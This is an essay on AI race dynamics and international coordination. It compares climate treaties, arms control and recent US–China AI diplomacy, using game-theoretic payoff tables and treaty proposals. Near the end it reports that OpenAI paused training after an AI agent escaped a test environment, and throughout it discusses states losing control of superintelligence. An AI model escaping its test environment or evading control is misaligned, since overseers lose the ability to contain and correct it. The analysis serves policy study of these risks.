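Suppose there are *n* teams, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Teams settle at that level of safety, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

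The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies them to capabilities between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
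| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities raises it too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind must drop precautions to stay ahead, but might have kept them if it hadn't known how close the rival was. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

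The result about knowledge need not count against verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. An inspector could confirm that a state has not begun a forbidden training run without revealing how good its researchers are. In any case, AI companies publish test scores for their new models, so rivals already have a fair idea of how they compare.

The model offers limited support for pessimism about treaties because it restricts what the teams can choose. They decide how carefully to build AI, but they can't decide not to build it, and they can't negotiate. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a win by a rival it hates. It can therefore show how a race becomes dangerous, but not whether states would agree to stop one.

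### Is AI harder than climate?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues for the pessimist's third step, that AI has the same structure as climate change but with stronger temptations to defect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The essay presents overfishing and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas that become stag hunts as the damage mounts. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they defect, so the outcome depends on trust. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone.

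The essay gives three reasons why AI will not change in the same way. First, fishing stops being profitable once the fish are gone, but the prize for building AGI first doesn't shrink, and the winner's lead may grow. Second, fishing fleets meet every season and can punish a cheat, while the race to AGI may have only one round. Third, anyone can see that a fishery has collapsed, but a state can't easily see how far ahead a rival's laboratory is or how carelessly it works.

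The essay is too optimistic about climate change. In the ten-country example, worse damage makes each cut more valuable, and once a country's own share of that value exceeds the cost, it does best to cut, whatever the others do. The dilemma then disappears without first becoming a stag hunt, so the outcome never depends on trust. Three decades of increasingly visible warming have also not transformed the climate talks.

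The essay's argument is stronger for AI, though its claim that there is only one round needs qualification. Developers release new models every few months, so governments have many chances to observe and respond to each other. The race would become a single round only near the end, if one side were about to pull decisively ahead.

The third step has a bigger gap, which *Why AGI is not like climate change* itself points out near its end. A racer gets the prize only if it keeps control of what it builds.

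### When the racer is also at risk

The risk of losing control of an AI can change whether racing to build it is worthwhile, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 if it keeps control of its AI, but both states get −100 if it doesn't. If the probability of losing control is *p*, the expected payoff from racing alone is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is less than 6 when *p* is above about 3.6 per cent, so above that level a state does better to hold back if its rival does.

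To find a state's best response to a rival that races, suppose that a state that holds back gets 0 if the rival succeeds. Suppose also that if both race, each has an even chance of winning and *p* stays the same. One state's payoffs are then as follows.

| What the two states do | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −1 | −5 |
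| Both race | 3.95 | −0.25 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 1 per cent and a stag hunt at 5 per cent, because at 5 per cent each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

A stag hunt can still end in a race if the states don't trust each other to hold back. When *p* is 5 per cent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 76 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 10 per cent, it needs to be only 39 per cent sure. The more dangerous the technology looks, the less trust an agreement requires, and good verification could supply some of that trust. The danger might also rise when both sides race, because each cuts corners. If *p* is 5 per cent for a lone racer but above about 9.5 per cent for two, a state does better to stay out even when its rival races.

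A climate free rider faces no comparable risk. In the ten-country example, a country that refuses to cut emissions saves 4 and loses 1, and the other nine bear the rest of the harm. A state that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence suffers the full catastrophe along with everyone else. The third step is right that AI offers a larger prize than burning coal and that a state has more to fear from a rival's defection, but it omits the danger a state faces from its own defection.

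Several published models give the same result. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, treats mutual restraint as worth nothing, which makes racing more attractive than in the example above. Even so, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 per cent risk if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to people who say nobody can leave the race, including one who wrote that ["winner takes all, and there is no pause button"](S16).

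Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. States have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but a technology that powerful is also the most likely to provoke a war or escape control.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where a small lead counts for a lot, their formulas make restraint the best response to restraint once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state should hold back even if its rival races. For a state that is behind, with only a one-in-five chance of winning if both hold back, the 1.6 threshold rises to 3.1, because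 cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Their "pause" is milder than a ban, since one of the two states still eventually builds superintelligence, but does so safely.

### What leaders believe

All these results depend on what governments think the risk is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no well-informed state would race. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they describe the gamble a reckless state might take as a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. With the payoffs in the example above, that gamble is worth 4.5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. But a leader who valued catastrophe at −50 instead of −100 would expect 7 from racing alone, and would therefore race.

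Their answer to such a leader is the threat of force. If the great powers believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they could threaten a country that tried, and even a leader who thought the danger was imaginary would have to take the threat seriously. This deals with a small country that has the wrong beliefs, but not with the United States or China having them.

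Yudkowsky's critic replied that governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and that point applies to both. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that countries tend to speed up when they think the gains from being first exceed the risks. When they think the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. Roussel and colleagues believe perceptions are moving the right way, citing opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Britain's 2023 summit, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025, so the trend among governments is less steady than they suggest.

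Even developers who believe in the danger may keep racing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, and both are still building. They may think that everyone else will race regardless, in which case they are stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. Or each may think his own company is more careful than its rivals. Suppose a developer in the example puts its own risk of losing control at 2 per cent and its rival's at 20. Racing alone is then worth 7.8 to it, and holding back while the rival races is worth −20. If both developers think this way, each has a reason to race whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma again even though both take the danger seriously.

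### What stops them agreeing

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, doubts that the obstacles are as great as people assume. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) named four men who have warned of the danger while building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Grace asked what would prevent them from pausing if they decided to do it together, since they are rich, capable and used to getting their way. They would need China's leader too, and she wondered whether the trouble was that none of them could contact him.

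Investors could replace a chief executive who stopped building AI, researchers could leave to start new companies, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree among themselves. These difficulties are real, but governments could do something about them. An agreement on AI would also need the consent of few people. A climate treaty has to change how billions of people heat their homes and travel to work, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. In Barrett's model, only small groups can sustain agreements that require a lot of their members.

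Altman has since moved some way towards Grace's suggestion. In September 2026 he said AI companies needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety, and hinted at a joint plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and says countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

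Whether China would join depends partly on whether it is racing for the same thing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. The aims of Chinese companies are less clear. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it as a reason for the United States not to pause.

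## Whether failure on climate predicts failure on AI

Even if the climate treaties failed and states have a stronger incentive to defect on AI than on climate, the pessimist still has to show that failure on climate is strong evidence of failure on AI. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, debated this question in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), a dialogue between himself and an opponent who represents the colleagues who disagreed with him.

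On nuclear weapons, Shlegeris points to decades of near misses and reckless decisions. His opponent points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and says that coordination failures have not led to anything very bad. In response, Shlegeris cites climate change, state bioweapons programmes and the response to covid. The opponent replies that climate change will make the world only a few per cent worse off, and that states would do better on problems with "actual big stakes". Shlegeris sees no sign of that. He says that politicians don't know the stakes on climate are so low, and that states handled nuclear weapons no better than lesser problems.

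Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the opponent in a comment. He argued that the lack of really bad failures so far points to some "filter" that makes them unlikely, even if nobody knows what it is. Another commenter objected that nobody would be around to observe a failure that killed everyone. But no human-caused disaster has killed even a tenth of humanity, as a reply pointed out, and survivors would have noticed that. (The Second World War killed about 2 per cent.)

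A filter against disasters is hard to rely on when nobody can identify it. If it works because leaders fear for their own lives, it will work for AI only if they believe AI could kill them. If it works because small disasters usually give warning of large ones, it might not prevent an AI disaster.

### How far one failure moves a forecast

Made-up numbers can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a forecaster thinks the bleak view, that states generally cannot coordinate on global problems, is as likely as the hopeful view, that they often can. States have a 5 per cent chance of restraining AI if the bleak view is right and 40 per cent if the hopeful view is. Before looking at any past cases, the forecaster would put the chance of restraint at the average, 22.5 per cent.

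Counting climate as a failure lowers the forecast for successful coordination on AI. If the chance of failure on climate was 95 per cent on the bleak view and 60 per cent on the hopeful view, because climate change may be too hard even for states that usually cooperate, the probability of the bleak view rises to 95/(95 + 60), or 61 per cent, and the forecast for AI falls to about 18.5 per cent. If cooperative states would have failed on climate only 20 per cent of the time, the failure is stronger evidence for the bleak view, and the forecast falls to 11 per cent.

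The Montreal Protocol on ozone succeeded. Suppose its chance of success was 5 per cent on the pessimistic view and 40 per cent on the optimistic one.

| Cases counted | Forecast for AI if climate was very hard (60%) | Forecast for AI if climate was easier (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Climate | 18.5% | 11% |
| Climate and ozone | 34% | 27% |

An optimist who counted only ozone would get 36 per cent. The choice of cases therefore matters more than any calculation that follows it.

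The chance of success on ozone under the bleak view was probably higher than the optimist's 5 per cent, though. Rich countries stood to gain from banning CFCs even if they acted alone, so states that were bad at coordinating might well have banned them. If the chance was 30 per cent, climate and ozone together give 21 per cent, almost exactly the forecaster's starting figure.

The forecast stays between 5 and 40 per cent however many cases the forecaster adds. Those two limits depend on how hard AI is compared with earlier problems, and the forecaster can't get them by counting old treaties.

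### Where AI and climate differ

Five conditions affect how hard each problem is.

| Condition | Climate | AI | Which is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential parties | A few large emitters, but nearly 200 governments in the talks | The United States and China, with others to follow | AI |
| Cost of abstaining | Modest for a country that cuts emissions alone | Lost wealth and perhaps military inferiority | Climate |
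| Verification | Fairly easy to estimate from fuel use | Possible in principle, largely untested | Climate |
| Time available | Decades, with repeated attempts | Possibly a few years | Climate |
| Danger threshold | Uncertain, but with agreed temperature goals | Unknown | Climate, slightly |

The small number of parties is AI's one advantage over climate, and a large one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Two governments could therefore begin an agreement but couldn't sustain it alone. Scher and colleagues expect them to attract nearly all other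 countries with access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions if that is not enough.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI systems, but they concede that their plan would forgo valuable new ones, give away the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. No climate treaty has called for a great power to surrender a military advantage. But a government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would think it was giving up much less by not building one.

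Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that very few companies can make, which makes verification easier. But as algorithms improve, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller facilities. By contrast, the carbon dioxide released by burning a tonne of coal doesn't change from year to year.

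Governments have less time to act on AI than they had on ozone. Their first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, committed them only to studying the problem, and binding limits followed two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential. An AI agreement would need limits in place from the start, before governments had worked out when to relax them.

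Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues propose a deliberately low limit. That would give inspectors a definite number to check, but a government still would not know how much danger it added by going slightly over. The students in the Magdeburg experiments were in much the same position, and they failed even after agreeing on a target.

A pessimist could conclude from this that states failed to coordinate on climate, the easier problem, and will surely fail on AI, the harder one. That follows if they failed on climate because cutting emissions was too costly. It is much less convincing if they failed because too many countries had to agree, since an AI agreement between the United States and China would not need the consent of every oil exporter.

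### The nuclear record

The prediction also depends on which past cases are used as the reference class. Two rivals who distrust each other and want to limit a dangerous technology look more like the United States and the Soviet Union than like the 190-odd countries in the climate talks. Those two reached agreements, some with intrusive checks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), each side let the other make short-notice inspections and keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock.

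Finke notes that John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and says beliefs like this led states to accept international inspectors. This is some evidence that states coordinate better when they think the stakes are high.

Arms control agreements often don't last, however.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended or weakened |
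|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice that it was leaving |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| START I | 1994–2009 | It reached its time limit |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty then expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | The United States withdrew in 2018 |

None of these agreements ended because inspectors caught a secret programme. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended New START, and said it would still respect the limits on warheads. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to its deal even after the United States left, though Iran began breaching it as American sanctions tightened. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale, had no inspections. Good verification seems to help against hidden cheating,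 but it can't stop a government from leaving a treaty.

The nuclear record is worse for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The two powers limited their arsenals only after each had built thousands of weapons. A treaty against superintelligence would have to succeed where the Baruch Plan failed, and before anyone had built such a system. Two earlier treaties are partial precedents. Finke points out that the Washington treaty restricted warships nobody had yet designed, and that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty made both sides give up a possible future advantage.

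### Two plans built on arms control

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. Their draft agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²². Training some capable models of 2025 took only a few times as many operations as the ban would allow.

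The draft agreement would require anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build, because otherwise the limits on training would soon have little effect. The United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus through an executive council, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

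MIRI's *Summary* traces much of this to earlier treaties. The ban is modelled on the first article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the consolidation of chips on START I, and the short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks against it. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

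Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. They admit that neither the United States nor China currently has the will to agree to them, so they propose starting with joint promises and communication channels, then adding advance notice of large training runs and, later, binding limits.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, proposes a less permanent halt. It is a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. Alexander, who helped write it, explained and endorsed it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

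In the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The planners think China would plausibly agree because it shares many American worries and is currently behind, so it would benefit from a deal that keeps the two countries level. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AIs roughly match the best human minds, and spend about ten years using those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

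Alexander does not expect the deal to last for ever. He thinks it should achieve its purpose "within a decade or two", citing the fate of START and the Iran deal. The small share of chips that inspectors missed would also become more dangerous with time, and better technology would eventually make powerful AI too cheap to monitor.

A climate treaty that collapsed after fifteen years would have failed, because emissions would rise again, but an AI treaty that lasted fifteen years might have succeeded if researchers used the time well. Pessimists rarely consider this difference, which weakens the comparison with climate. Plan A is still poor evidence that anyone will sign such a treaty. It takes care to make China's consent believable but simply assumes that an American president would be wise enough to make the offer.

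Neither plan removes the problem of how to end an agreement. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified conditions for ending once it had done its work. They mostly set rules for members that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end.

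Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken about that long and members might need to respond to a country outside the agreement. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more time to prepare but might deter some governments from joining. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date is also risky, because developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race.

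### What governments have done about AI

AI diplomacy is only a few years old but is more direct evidence than either climate or nuclear weapons, because it involves the governments and technology in question. It began quite well, when the United States and China both signed the declaration at Britain's summit in 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports Britain's explanation that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security.

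The refusal was less serious than it looks, because the statement bound nobody to anything. The AI researcher Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". That two governments declined to endorse a weak text is little evidence of whether they would accept a strong one. The statement does show that a summit meant to build on promises about safety could drop the subject within two years.

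In March 2026 the London think tank Chatham House judged binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible". In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential details of its models and their training. China's objection is a serious problem for both MIRI's draft and Plan A, which depend on such access.

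Wilkinson and colleagues think progress may have to wait for a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to stricter rules for banks. They concede that the response to covid was disjointed, so a crisis does not guarantee cooperation. Governments were also still able to learn from Chernobyl and the financial crisis, but they might not be after an uncontrolled superintelligence.

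No such crisis had occurred when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, but he and Donald Trump agreed on two modest steps. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House's name for the dialogue, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, and the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

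As of mid-November, neither the US nor the Chinese government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is still a precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons nine years later, though governments may have less time than that to reach an agreement on AI.

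The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would restrict how armies use AI without slowing its development. Around the same time, Washington imposed new curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the strains on the relationship. MIRI and Plan A call for the two countries to control chips together, but so far the United States has used chip controls against China.

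Progress through the United Nations has been slower. The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Wilkinson and colleagues note that the UN generally cannot override powerful states. In September 2026 Sam Altman urged the Security Council to support shared standards for the most advanced AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). For now, a deal between the United States and China looks more achievable than a global treaty.

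Companies have also begun to propose limits. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people, a limit that resembles the moving ceiling in Plan A. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules because cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says it was set back in this way in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

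But as Constantin reports, the proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names no one to check that laboratories comply, and sets no penalty for those that don't. The Paris Agreement has no penalties either, though it does require governments to report what they have done.
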